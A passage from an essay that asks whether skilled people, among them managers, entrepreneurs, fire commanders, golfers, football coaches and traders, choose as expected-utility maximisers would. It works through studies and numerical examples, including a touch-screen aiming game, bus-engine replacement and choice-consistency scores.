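In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) compared how decision theorists define risk with the findings of then-recent studies of managers. They concluded that managers take risks and show preferences about risk, but don't arrive at them by comparing probability distributions. Managers are quite insensitive to estimates of how likely outcomes are, even though executives usually have more time than fire commanders and have staff who can estimate probabilities for them. Their decisions depend heavily on the performance target they are paying attention to, and they distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling.

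Shapira's survey of 700 managers, reported in *Risk Taking*, found that they imagine possible scenarios instead of estimating probabilities. The need to stay in control and to avoid particularly dangerous results strongly influenced their choices.

Managers' insensitivity to probability seems to be the clearest conflict with expected utility theory, but whether it is a conflict depends on whose estimates they are ignoring. Suppose a manager thinks a project has a 0.3 chance of failing, then sees a staff forecast and gives it one fifth of the weight in her revised estimate. If the forecast is 0.1, her revised estimate is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26. If the forecast is three times as high, at 0.3, her revised estimate is only 0.3. She could be maximising expected utility and still seem to ignore the forecast.

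She would have good reason to be wary of such forecasts. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from executives over ten years. The executives' ranges were supposed to contain the actual return 80 per cent of the time, but did so only 36 per cent of the time. Those who did badly at this were also miscalibrated about their own firms. However, people who give such narrow ranges are overconfident in their forecasts, so it seems unlikely that executives generally ignore probabilities because they know the estimates are unreliable.

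The effect of targets is harder to explain. Suppose one project will certainly earn $9 million and another has equal chances of earning $12 million or $4 million. An executive with a target of $10 million may choose the second, because only it can reach the target. With a target of $8 million, the same executive may choose the first. If a bonus depends on the target, changing the target changes the outcomes, and a utility function can reflect that. But if the target is just a figure that came up in a meeting, the model fits only if the executive's utilities shift with their attention, and Suppes's warning about adjustable parameters applies.

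Executives may have good reason to distinguish risk-taking from gambling. In decision theory, launching a product and betting in a casino are equivalent if the odds and outcomes are the same. But an executive may expect to improve the odds of the launch after committing to it, which nobody can do with a roulette wheel. That expectation would fit Shapira's finding about control, and it would mean that the odds aren't the same.

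### Entrepreneurs who distrust predictions

Dew, Read and colleagues (2009), in *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making*, asked 27 expert entrepreneurs and 37 MBA students to find a market for an imaginary game about starting a business. Participants thought aloud as they worked, so the study didn't rely on their memory. They first said what information they would want, then received market research and made a series of decisions, with no time limit.

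The researchers found the experts through a list of America's most successful entrepreneurs and a list of national award winners. To qualify, an expert had to have founded a company, stayed with it for more than ten years and taken it public. The experts had founded seven companies on average. Most of the students had worked for large organisations, and 87 per cent had never founded a company.

The students tended to use the market research to choose a group of customers and then followed textbook methods for reaching them. The experts gave the predictions less weight, ignored them, or argued against taking them seriously. They concentrated on what they could control, even if this meant changing their goals.

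Dew and colleagues call the experts' approach effectuation. The entrepreneur starts with the means available and considers what they could produce, rather than choosing a goal and then looking for the means to achieve it. A cook does the same when planning dinner around what is in the kitchen. The entrepreneur also looks for partners early and lets them help decide what the business will be. For example, a fashion designer might sign contracts with large distributors and then design the clothes they have agreed on, instead of trying to predict next season's fashions. When surprises happen, the entrepreneur tries to use them rather than avoid them.

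Affordable loss is the part of effectuation most directly relevant to expected utility. A conventional investor estimates each project's likely return, adjusts for risk, and picks the best. An effectual entrepreneur considers how much she could bear to lose. She might put a small part of her savings and two years into a project she thinks is worth that much, whether or not it will pay more than her present job.

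Limiting a venture to an affordable loss can still be consistent with maximising expected utility. Suppose a product has a one in ten chance of selling. Developing and launching it costs $220,000, and it brings in $500,000 if it sells. Paying for everything at the start has an expected value of 0.1 × 500,000 − 220,000 = −$170,000. But if the entrepreneur can first spend $20,000 on a trial that will show whether the product sells, and pay the remaining $200,000 only if it does, the expected value is 0.1 × (500,000 − 200,000) − 20,000 = $10,000. A person who never risks more than $20,000 on an untested idea would make the same choice here as someone who maximises expected profit.

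If the chance of success falls to one in twenty, the trial still costs $20,000 and is just as affordable, but its expected value is now −$5,000. Someone who maximises expected profit would stop running such trials, while someone who looked only at affordability would carry on. The experts' dislike of predictions suggests that they might carry on, but it isn't conclusive, because an entrepreneur could ignore written forecasts and still notice that hardly anything is selling.

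The comparison with students also has weaknesses. The experts were older and had succeeded in business, while the students were learning the methods that effectuation rejects. The study can't separate the effect of founding companies from the effects of age, wealth and schooling. Experienced managers would make a better comparison group, and Dew, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Microfoundations for New Market Creation*, later repeated the exercise with expert managers instead of students. Sarasvathy, Dew and colleagues (2007), in *Effectual entrepreneurial expertise*, also analysed 27 expert entrepreneurs thinking aloud, so that paper and the 2009 study may not be independent evidence.

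Nobody sold the imaginary game, so we don't know whether the experts' decisions would have made more money. The sample also leaves out founders who thought the same way and failed. To find out whether a way of thinking improves results, researchers need something like a trial that trains only some entrepreneurs in it.

### When a practised response deserves trust

Klein admired expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. They spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argue that skilled intuition develops under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to provide reliable cues to what will happen, and the person needs enough chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear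 feedback.

They adopt Simon's view that intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation brings to mind something the person has learned, and that provides the answer. The person may not know what the cue was. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers identified the signs the nurses were using by asking them about particular babies. Some of these signs hadn't yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

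A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker is an example, because good players learn to recognise favourable bets even though they often lose them. Picking individual stocks is not, because if public information could predict a stock's performance, the price would already reflect it. In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients himself and his hunches seemed to be confirmed.

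Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because a mistaken intuition can feel just as convincing as a skilled one. Professionals are also often skilled at only part of their job. An auditor who is good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

By these standards, fighting house fires is a good way to learn judgement, and starting companies is a much worse one. A fire commander sees hundreds of fires and usually finds out within minutes whether an order worked. The experts in the effectuation study had founded about seven companies each, the results of a new venture can take years to appear, and luck plays a large part in them. The founders' shared distrust of forecasts may be wise, but they had far fewer chances than fire commanders to find out whether it was.

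Even when both conditions are met, a learned response may not take proper account of rare disasters. Suppose roofs with a certain feel collapse in one fire out of 500. A commander who attends 200 such fires has a 67 per cent chance (0.998 to the power of 200) of never seeing a collapse. A maximiser might give even a small chance of losing a crew more weight than anything else. From experience alone, the commander would probably conclude that there was nothing to worry about, so the warning has to come from colleagues, training or accident reports.

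### How far to trust the accounts

The fire commanders were describing events from memory. About a third of the incidents had happened within the previous three months, but four had happened more than five years earlier. Klein and colleagues recognised this problem, and knew of experiments in which people misreported what had influenced their behaviour. They therefore asked the officers to recreate what they had seen and heard, and looked first for signs that the officers had compared options or followed a rule. The officers kept insisting that they hadn't considered alternatives, so they probably weren't just saying what the interviewers wanted to hear.

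The officers might still have weighed options without being aware of it, in which case the interviews would show only that the weighing wasn't conscious. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, explain that as a skill becomes automatic, people lose track of the steps involved, and their descriptions of their own strategies are often incomplete or wrong. Klein and colleagues treated their interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than as firm evidence for their model.

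The counts also depend on the researchers' judgement. Officers usually couldn't name any alternatives, so interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested options themselves. A different team might have divided the same fires into more or fewer decisions. Members of the research team checked each other's coding but didn't formally measure their agreement. Dew and colleagues measured agreement with an outside coder who didn't know their hypotheses, and reported an average of 0.82.

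Klein and colleagues did not measure the quality of the fire commanders' decisions. They chose officers by rank and experience, and some fire departments picked the officers themselves. The researchers also found errors of judgement in some of the incidents. Larrick and Feiler warn against choosing experts by reputation and then studying how they reason, because an astrologer can reason fluently about the stars without being able to predict anything. They reserve the word "expertise" for superior performance that a person can reproduce.

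Other kinds of evidence support at least part of the recognition model. In a study that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of the features visible in them, or from a list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Experienced doctors did worse with the list, even when they also saw the photograph, presumably because the list interfered with how they usually picked out what mattered. Chess masters thinking aloud quickly came up with a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves and worse ones. Kahneman and Klein report that researchers have replicated the recognition model in system design, military command and the management of offshore oil installations, and have tested it in the laboratory.

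It therefore seems likely that experts often act on the first good option that occurs to them, without consciously calculating expected utilities.

### Telling a stored policy from a maximiser

A fire commander who considers only one option may still choose the one that a maximiser would. The commander and others may have compared options earlier, over hundreds of fires, by trying different actions, seeing the results and keeping what worked. The commander would then be following a stored policy, or set of patterns of action. If the learning went well, that policy may be nearly optimal for the situations that shaped it.

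One of the fireground interviews suggests that such a policy can be sensitive to what is at stake. At an ordinary house fire, the commander sent a hose crew in through the house without considering any other option, though attacking from the back might have been quicker. When the interviewers asked about this, he explained that spraying from the back drives the fire further into the house. But he added that it might be right if nobody was inside, if the house wasn't worth saving, or if neighbouring buildings were in danger.

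We can test whether a commander like this maximises expected utility by changing the stakes or the probabilities. Suppose entering an occupied house is worth 10 if the roof holds and −90 if it falls, and staying out is worth 0. A maximiser then enters if the chance of collapse is below 10 per cent. If the house is empty and entering is worth only 1 when the roof holds, the limit falls to about 1 per cent. At a 5 per cent chance of collapse, a maximiser therefore enters the occupied house and stays out of the empty one.

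A better test uses a change that commanders haven't experienced, because they have attended fires in both occupied and empty houses and could have learned a separate response for each. Suppose builders start using a new roofing material that looks and feels the same in a fire but raises the chance of collapse from 5 to 12 per cent. Going into an occupied house is now worth 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 90 = −2. A maximiser who believes a briefing about the new roofs will stay out at the next fire, while a commander who relies only on the stored policy will keep going in until experience or retraining changes it.

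Next, suppose new equipment halves the loss from a collapse to −45. Going in is then worth 8.8 − 5.4 = +3.4, so the maximiser goes back in. A commander who has merely become more cautious about the new roofs stays out. Researchers could try this in simulated fires, which Calderwood, Crandall and Baynes used to study expert and novice commanders in *Protocol Analysis of Expert/Novice Command Decision Making during Simulated Fire Ground Incidents*. They would have to make sure the commanders believed the new information, since someone who distrusts a briefing may ignore it for good reason.

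The interviews give only indirect evidence about whether people would adjust their choices as a maximiser would if circumstances changed. The executives' insensitivity to probability estimates suggests that many wouldn't, though the executives may not have believed the estimates. The rescues from the car and the overpass are some evidence that people would adjust. Both commanders worked out what would happen if they tried something unusual, so they weren't limited to a fixed list of responses. But they were checking whether an action would work, which doesn't require trading probabilities against losses at any particular rate.

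The pumping-station fire shows what can happen when experienced people have no suitable policy. An oil tank ruptured in midwinter and the oil caught fire near other tanks that could have exploded. The site had no water and very little foam. Six small-town fire companies had to work together, and none had seen anything like it. Klein and colleagues report that here the chiefs tried to list their options and work out the advantages of each, as textbooks recommend. They made little progress for two days and spent the third just planning. One commander said that "our heads were like stone". The companies contained the fire after a week, largely thanks to consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what was needed.

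This suggests that the chiefs' skill lay mostly in what they had learned about familiar fires, and much less in a general ability to work out the best action from probabilities and stakes. But it was only one fire, and at first nobody was clearly in command. The wind chill was −40 °F, so most of the firefighters had to wear masks, which made it hard for them to tell who was giving the orders.

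## How close skilled performance comes to the optimum

Interviews with the fire commanders can't show how good their decisions were, because nobody knows what the best order at each fire would have been. Researchers can measure how close skilled people come to maximising expected utility only on tasks where they can calculate the best action without looking at what people do. This is easier with laboratory games than with professional records, but professionals have more practice and more to lose.

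### Touching a target beside a penalty

In 2003 the psychologists Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy tested people with a game in which a green circle appears on a touch screen, partly overlapped by a red one. Touching the green circle wins points, touching the red circle loses points, and touching the overlap does both. The player has well under a second to respond, too little time to control exactly where the finger lands.

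The best place to aim depends on how widely the player's touches scatter. Researchers work it out as follows:

1. They let the player practise, and measure how far the touches land from the point aimed at.
2. For one possible aiming point, they calculate the probability of landing in the green circle only, the red circle only, the overlap, or neither.
3. They multiply each probability by the points it brings and add up the results.
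4. They repeat this for other aiming points and pick the one with the highest total.

The table does this for a player whose touches scatter with a standard deviation of 4 mm. The green circle is worth 100 points and the red one −500, so the overlap is worth −400.

| Aiming point | Red only | Overlap | Green only | Neither | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the red circle | 6.6% | 52.3% | 37.0% | 4.0% | −205 |
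| Near the centre of the green circle | 1.3% | 30.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | −67 |
| Away from the red circle | 0% | 4.6% | 62.6% | 32.8% | +44 |
| Further away still | 0% | 0.7% | 37.6% | 61.7% | +35 |

Each aiming point is a gamble whose probabilities the player isn't told. A player who aims at the best of these four points misses both circles about a third of the time.

In the first experiment, five practised people each made 360 touches, with four arrangements of the circles and a penalty of either zero or 500 points. They scored close to the most that anyone with their scatter could have scored. A later study of a similar game, *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, compared where 15 adults aimed with the best aiming points for each of them. When the best point moved by 1 mm, the adults moved their aim by 0.97 mm on average. But the best points accounted for only about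 half of the variation in where they aimed, so individual players were less exact than one would infer from the average.

Aiming points are a stricter test than scores. In the table, a player who aims further away than necessary still averages 35 points instead of 44, so a good score doesn't prove that the player found the best point. An error in the other direction loses far more points.

Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007), in *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, had 16 people touch a target whose value fell steadily to zero. Suppose the target starts at 100 points and reaches zero after a second. A player who hits it 60 per cent of the time in 0.4 seconds, 80 per cent in 0.5 and 90 per cent in 0.6 would average 36, 40 and 36 points, so 0.5 seconds is best. The researchers couldn't distinguish the performance of 13 of the 16 people from the optimum, even though they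 tested each person with two rates of decline.

People do worse in other movement games. *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation* used a game in which people quickly moved a pen forward and back, trying to get close to a line without crossing it. They chose poor aiming points, as in earlier experiments of this kind, and showing them how much their own movements varied didn't help. So the good results with the two circles don't show that people plan every movement optimally.

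### The same gambles in movement and in writing

Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy also point out, in *Decision Making, Movement Planning, and Statistical Decision Theory* (2008), that people often misjudge probabilities in economic tasks but come close to maximising expected gain in equivalent movement tasks. This might be because people are better at movement, or only because the experiments differ in other ways. For example, in a typical economic experiment people choose once between written gambles, while players in the touching game make hundreds of attempts and see each result.

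Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009), in *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task*, gave the same people the same gambles both in writing and as movements. The experimenter turns a written gamble into a movement by setting the difficulty of a target according to how widely the person's touches scatter. Someone whose touches scatter by 4 mm in each direction will hit a circle with a radius of 7.2 mm about 80 per cent of the time, and one with a radius of 2.7 mm about 20 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of $36 then becomes a $36 reward for hitting the larger circle.

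In the first experiment, people took more risks when the gambles were movements. The second experiment was designed to find out why. It used 120 pairs of gambles, with prizes from $30 to $150 and probabilities from 0.2 to 0.96. Wu and colleagues built many of the pairs in ladders like this one:

| Step | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $36 |
| 2 | 48% chance of $30 | 40% chance of $36 |
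| 3 | 72% chance of $30 | 60% chance of $36 |
| 4 | 96% chance of $30 | 80% chance of $36 |

The two gambles on each step have the same expected winnings, for example $7.20 on step 1 and $28.80 on step 4. Moving up a step multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so it can't change which gamble has the higher expected utility. Someone who obeys Independence and prefers the safer gamble on one step will prefer it on all four. This problem is related to Allais's.

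The researchers allowed for people who don't obey Independence by giving each probability p a weight, exp(−(−ln p)^γ). If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability and the person maximises expected utility. If γ is 0.7, a probability of 0.2 counts as 0.25 and one of 0.96 counts as 0.90. If γ is 1.3, the same probabilities count as 0.16 and 0.98. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount and has a γ of 0.7 takes the riskier gamble on step 1 and the safer one on step 4. With a γ of 1.3, they do the opposite.

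With written gambles, people gave small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, as in most economic experiments. In the movement task, the same people did the reverse. The way they valued the prizes did not differ consistently between the two tasks. So neither task showed them maximising expected utility, and a model fitted to their movements would have predicted the wrong kind of error in their written choices.

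The weights might partly reflect mistaken beliefs. Someone who thinks they hit a target 90 per cent of the time, but really hits it 80 per cent, will seem to give an 80 per cent chance too much weight. But overconfidence alone would also make small targets look easier, so it can't explain why people gave small probabilities too little weight. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* avoids the problem by offering the same reward for every target. People then only have to choose the target they are most likely to hit, and distorting the probabilities doesn't change the best choice as long as they stay in the same order.

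The reversal may not hold for movement in general. *Threat affects risk preferences in movement decision making* compared arm movements with leaning the whole body, at ground level and on a raised platform. In both kinds of movement, people gave small probabilities too much weight, contrary to what Wu and colleagues found. The raised platform strengthened this tendency when people leaned. So a person's attitude to risk can change with the movement and the setting, even if the probabilities and prizes stay the same.

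### Running to catch a ball

People often cite catching a ball as a skill that needs no calculation of probabilities. To predict where the ball will land, a fielder would have to allow for its speed and spin, the wind and air resistance. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman proposed that fielders only have to watch how the ball rises in their view.

Without air resistance, a ball that lands 15 metres from the batter after 3 seconds is 9.8 metres high after one second and again after two. A fielder standing at the landing point is 10 metres from the spot beneath the ball after one second and 5 metres from it after two. The tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up is the ball's height divided by this distance, so it grows steadily, from zero at the start to 0.98 and then 1.96. For a fielder standing 5 metres too far back, the last two values are 0.65 and 0.98, so the growth slows.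 For one standing 3 metres too close, they are 1.4 and 4.9, so it speeds up. A fielder who runs in when the growth slows and back when it speeds up will therefore reach the ball without working out where it will land.

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) showed in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* that a maximiser may also behave in this way, even though this seems to be a clear case of a pattern of action that replaces maximisation. They simulated a fielder who sees the ball imperfectly, especially when not looking straight at it, and who runs more slowly backwards than forwards. The simulated fielder chooses movements to keep four quantities low: the expected final distance from the ball, uncertainty about the ball's final position, uncertainty along the way, and effort. After each small movement, it takes in new information and plans again.

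The researchers first copied an experiment with human fielders, in which the ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the fielder started about 6 metres from where it would land. The simulated fielder kept the tangent growing steadily, though nobody had programmed it to do this. Its path also fitted three other proposed rules, including keeping the horizontal direction of the ball constant. It fitted the rules about as closely as the human fielders' paths did, even when the researchers doubled all the distances.

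The rules were close to optimal only when the simulated fielder was fast enough to reach the ball while watching it and had time to react to what it saw. When the ball was going over its head too fast to reach by running backwards, the fielder turned away, ran forward at full speed, and looked for the ball again near the end. None of the rules fitted this path. Belousov and colleagues repeated the simulations with different reaction times and amounts of randomness in the ball's flight. The fielder relied more on prediction when its reactions were slow and the flight was predictable, and looked back at the ball more often when the flight was less predictable. It missed the ball when its reactions were slow and the flight was unpredictable.

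Good outfielders sometimes turn their backs on the ball and run to where it will land, so their skill includes more than Chapman's rule. But the simulations don't show that human fielders minimise these four costs. The researchers themselves chose the costs, and didn't test new human catchers. A fielder who had learned one rule for balls in front and another for balls overhead might run in much the same way.

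The best pattern also depends on what the pursuer wants, so it can differ between pursuers with the same beliefs about the target. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives the best paths towards a target moving at constant speed. If only effort matters on the way, the pursuer should head for where the target will be, but if staying near the target matters throughout, the pursuer should move more directly towards where the target is now.

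### When to replace a bus engine

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to use people's choices to estimate what they want. The economist John Rust did this in 1987 for Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher had to decide whether to replace each bus's engine. Rust had about ten years of monthly records and based his main estimates on 104 buses.

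The model works like this:

1. The state of a bus is the number of miles it has run since its last engine replacement.
2. Keeping the engine costs an amount that increases with its mileage, including both repairs and the trouble that breakdowns cause.
3. Replacing the engine costs a fixed amount and sets the mileage back to zero.
4. The bus runs an uncertain number of miles each month, with probabilities that Rust estimated from the records.
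5. For each option, Zurcher adds this month's cost to the expected cost of all later months, assuming that he will also make the best choices then. He picks the option with the lower total.
6. Each month he also knows things about the bus that aren't in the records, which Rust treated as random.

Without those unrecorded factors, the best policy would be to replace every engine at exactly the same mileage. Zurcher replaced engines at a little over 200,000 miles on average, but the mileages varied widely. Because the model treats the unrecorded factors as random, it gives a probability of replacement that increases with mileage. Rust then looked for the costs that made Zurcher's actual decisions most likely.

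A simpler example shows how the costs determine the threshold. Suppose a new engine costs $7,200, and monthly upkeep increases by $4 with each month of the engine's age. If the company replaces the engine every T months, it pays an average of 7,200/T + 2T dollars a month. This average is lowest, at $240, when the company replaces the engine every 60 months. If the price of an engine doubles, the best interval increases to about 85 months. A manager who has only learned to replace engines every 60 months wouldn't make this change.

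Rust inferred only some of Zurcher's beliefs and values from the company's records of his decisions, and assumed the rest. He assumed that Zurcher's expectations about the buses' mileage were accurate, so the model couldn't detect any mistakes in them. He also assumed the mathematical form of the upkeep costs and the random factors. He couldn't estimate precisely how much weight Zurcher gave to the future, so he chose a value himself. The model fitted better when Zurcher gave the future almost as much weight as the present than when he ignored it. If he ignored the future, upkeep costs had to rise with mileage more than twenty times as fast as in the other version to explain why he ever replaced an engine.

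Zurcher's decisions were therefore consistent with far-sighted cost minimisation, but Rust didn't compare them with an independently known best policy, which researchers do with the touching game. The model's main advantage over a simple mileage rule is that it predicts how many engines Zurcher would replace if their price changed. Rust calculated these predictions but couldn't test them, because Zurcher's records contained no large price change.

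### Professional traders and a seven-dollar gamble

Traders are paid to take risks, so they might be expected to choose between gambles more consistently than other people. In 2005 the economists John List and Michael Haigh gave small Allais gambles to professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and to students. *The quantum foundations of utility and value* lists the choices:

- In the first game, A pays $7 for certain. B has a 75 per cent chance of $7, a 20 per cent chance of $10 and a 5 per cent chance of nothing.
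- In the second game, A has a 25 per cent chance of $7 and B has a 20 per cent chance of $10. Both otherwise pay nothing.
- In the third game, people choose between A and B in each of the first two games, and chance decides which of them pays.

If winning nothing has a utility of zero, A is better in the first game whenever 0.25 times the utility of $7 is more than 0.2 times the utility of $10. The same condition applies in the second game, so a maximiser who isn't indifferent chooses A in both games or B in both.

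Many people don't maximise expected utility. In *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior*, a Japanese twin study, 1,199 people answered an Allais problem. Of these, 49 per cent chose the certain prize in the first question and the riskier gamble in the second, as Allais expected, while 6 per cent switched in the opposite direction. If people had switched only through carelessness, the two groups should have been about the same size. Another 44 per cent made choices that fit some utility function.

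List and Haigh found that some traders also broke Independence, but less often than the students. *Rethinking Economic Measurement Using Statistical Ensembles* adds that traders and students made nearly the same choices in the two simple games but differed in the combined game. It suggests that the traders recognised the combined game as a single gamble, while the students treated its parts separately. This doesn't explain why the students would do worse, because an expected-utility maximiser can safely consider each part separately.

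The result is some evidence that experience with risk carries over to an unfamiliar task. But people who are already more consistent may be more likely to become traders or to keep their jobs. Experience also doesn't remove every bias. In another experiment, traders from the same exchange were more prone than students to myopic loss aversion, the tendency to turn down good gambles because of looking at each result separately and giving losses extra weight.

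People are more likely to show Allais's pattern when the prizes are large and hypothetical than when they are small and real. Traders who choose consistently when the prize is $7 might therefore be inconsistent when it is $7 million.

### Putting for par and for birdie

Professional golfers have a clear aim and take thousands of shots under pressure. Each hole has a par, the number of strokes a good player should need, and finishing one stroke under par is called a birdie. In most professional tournaments the lowest total number of strokes wins, and missing a putt for birdie adds as much to that total as missing one for par. A golfer who cares only about the total should try equally hard at both.

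In 2011 the economists Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer reported on more than 2.5 million laser-measured putts by 421 professionals between 2004 and 2009. Birdie putts are usually longer than par putts, so Pope and Schweitzer adjusted for distance and other differences. They found that golfers holed birdie putts about 2 percentage points less often than similar par putts. Tiger Woods, then the best player in the world, also showed this difference.

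Pope and Schweitzer explained this by loss aversion. Golfers treat par as the standard, so missing a par putt feels like losing a stroke, while missing a birdie putt feels like failing to gain one. Golfers also tended to leave birdie putts short of the hole, which suggests that they were more cautious when trying to gain a stroke.

Another possible explanation is that a golfer putting for par has often already putted on the same green and learned something about its slope. But the difference remained when Pope and Schweitzer allowed for earlier putts and compared shots from very similar positions. Golfers might also value making par for its own sake, in which case their choices could still maximise some utility function. They would then be willing to give up prize money to make par on individual holes.

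Pope and Schweitzer estimated that a golfer who putted for birdies as accurately as for par would save about one stroke in a four-round tournament. For the top 20 players of 2008, this would have been worth an average of about $1.2 million each that year, assuming the other players' scores didn't change.

### Kicking on fourth down

In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If it fails, the other team takes over where the ball is. On fourth down, a team can try to gain the remaining distance (known as "going for it"), kick the ball far downfield to the other team or, if close enough, try to kick a field goal for three points.

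Suppose a team has a fourth down two yards from the other team's goal line, early in the game. A field goal is almost certain to succeed. Trying for a touchdown succeeds about three times in seven and usually brings seven points, including the kick that follows. Both choices therefore bring three points on average. But after any score, the other team receives the ball in a good position, worth perhaps 0.6 points to it. If the touchdown attempt fails, the other team starts just in front of its own goal line, which might give the first team an advantage of 1.5 points.

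Kicking is then worth 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 points. Going for it is worth 3/7 × (7 − 0.6) + 4/7 × 1.5 = 3.6 points. With these values, the team should go for it even if its chance of a touchdown is about 20 per cent.

The economist David Romer published calculations like these in 2006. He used more than 700 professional games from the 1998 to 2000 seasons to estimate the value of having the ball at each point on the field. Teams went for it too rarely to provide good data, so he estimated the chances of success from third downs. He studied only first-quarter decisions, when more points nearly always mean a better chance of winning and teams don't need to run down the clock or take desperate risks.

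On the 1,604 fourth downs where Romer's analysis favoured kicking, teams went for it only 9 times. On the 1,068 where it favoured going for it, they still kicked 959 times, or 90 per cent of the time. Romer estimated that a team following his recommendations would win about one more game every three seasons.

Teams may defend differently on fourth down than on third, and Romer's estimates are averages that leave out some of what a coach knows about the players. But local knowledge should sometimes favour kicking and sometimes going for it, so it doesn't easily explain why nearly all the errors are in one direction. A coach may also have been maximising something other than wins. If fans and owners blame a coach more when an unusual decision fails than when a conventional one does, kicking could be the best way to keep the job. The coach's choices would then be coherent, even though the team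 would win fewer games.

Coaches have since gone for it on fourth down much more often, especially from about 2018. The Philadelphia Eagles won the championship in February 2018 after a season in which they often did so. In the final they passed up an easy field goal and scored a touchdown instead. Teams now employ analysts who calculate how each option would affect the chance of winning. The change brought coaches closer to the maximiser's policy, which decades of experience and competition hadn't done. It came long after Romer's results were available and depended on people who did the calculations explicitly.

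### Errors that experience doesn't reveal

Golfers see the result of every putt, just as players in the touching game see the result of every touch, so quick feedback alone isn't enough to remove a bias. The size of the error also matters. In the example with the two circles, aiming near the centre of the green circle instead of away from the red one lowers the score by about 111 points a touch, which a player is likely to notice after a few attempts.

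A difference of 2 percentage points is much harder to notice. A golfer who holes about half of the putts from a certain distance would need about 5,000 birdie putts and 5,000 par putts from there to distinguish the bias from luck with reasonable confidence. Pope and Schweitzer's records contain an average of about 6,000 putts per golfer from all distances over six seasons, so no golfer could have discovered the bias from personal experience.

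Better fourth-down decisions would win a team about one extra game every three seasons. When a season had 16 games, that also amounted to about 2 percentage points per game. A coach would need hundreds of seasons with each policy to see the difference in the team's results. Romer needed fewer seasons because he analysed individual plays and combined the records of every team.

This suggests that practised behaviour can come very close to maximising expected utility when the same choice recurs often and a poor choice has obvious bad results. It can stay slightly wrong for a whole career when the resulting loss is small compared with the ordinary effects of luck. It also may not carry over to a new task. People in Wu and colleagues' experiment, for example, handled the same probabilities differently in a movement task and a written one.

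People can also win despite small biases. Suppose that without the birdie bias, one golfer would average 274 strokes in a tournament and another would average 278. If the bias adds a stroke to each average, the better player is still four strokes ahead. Even if only the better player has the bias, the lead is still three strokes.

Between equally good players, a bias of one stroke matters more, but luck still decides most tournaments. If each player's total has a standard deviation of 5.5 strokes, the biased player beats an otherwise equal rival about 45 per cent of the time. Competition would remove such a bias slowly, and wouldn't remove it at all if every player had it, much as all football teams once kicked too often.

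A contest can also change what a maximiser should do. A golfer who is two strokes behind on the last hole may need a risky shot that makes the average score worse but gives some chance of catching the leader. In other contests the difference is slight. *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* compares the aim that would earn the most points in a reaching game with the aim most likely to beat an opponent. The two were nearly the same, except that against a very cautious opponent it was slightly better to play safe. Most people in the game took more risk than either aim required.

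## Whether consistent choosers do better in life

A golfer who tries harder for par than for birdie can still be one of the best players in the world. If inconsistency usually does so little harm, consistent people may be no better off than anyone else. But if small losses add up over thousands of decisions about spending, saving and borrowing, they should affect people's wealth. Researchers test this by giving people a set of choices, scoring how consistent the choices are, and comparing the scores with how well those people are doing.

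### Scoring a set of choices

In one common test, a person divides points between two accounts, each equally likely to be the one that pays. Suppose that in the first round a point in the second account costs twice as much as a point in the first. The person can have 100 points in the first account, 50 in the second, or some mixture, and chooses 20 in the first and 40 in the second. In the next round the prices are swapped, and the person chooses 40 in the first and 20 in the second.

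No utility function that increases with points can fit both choices. In the first round, 40 and 20 would have used 40 + 2 × 20 = 80 of the 100 available, leaving enough for more points in both accounts, so the person seems to prefer 20 and 40 to 40 and 20. In the second round, 20 and 40 would have used only 80, so the person seems to prefer the reverse.

The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out such conflicts, including those that run through a chain of several choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a person's choices obey this axiom, some utility function fits all of them. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* explains that this function can always be continuous and concave, and assign more utility to more of everything.

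Few people obey the rule perfectly, so researchers often use the Afriat index, which measures how far every budget would have to shrink to remove the conflicts. A score of 1 means there are no conflicts. In the example, the index is 0.80 because the rejected mixture costs 80 per cent of the budget in each round.

A perfect score doesn't show that a person maximises expected utility. Someone who puts every point in the first account, whatever the prices, scores 1 because their choices fit a utility function that counts only that account. But when the first account is more expensive, this person could have had the same chance of a larger prize by using the other account.

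A person can also get a perfect consistency score by following a simple rule, without weighing anything up. Someone who always puts the same number of points in each account scores 1, and so does someone who always spends half the budget on each. The second rule produces the same choices as maximising the expected logarithm of points. Someone who thinks hard about every round may make a few slips and score lower.

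### How many people pass the stricter test

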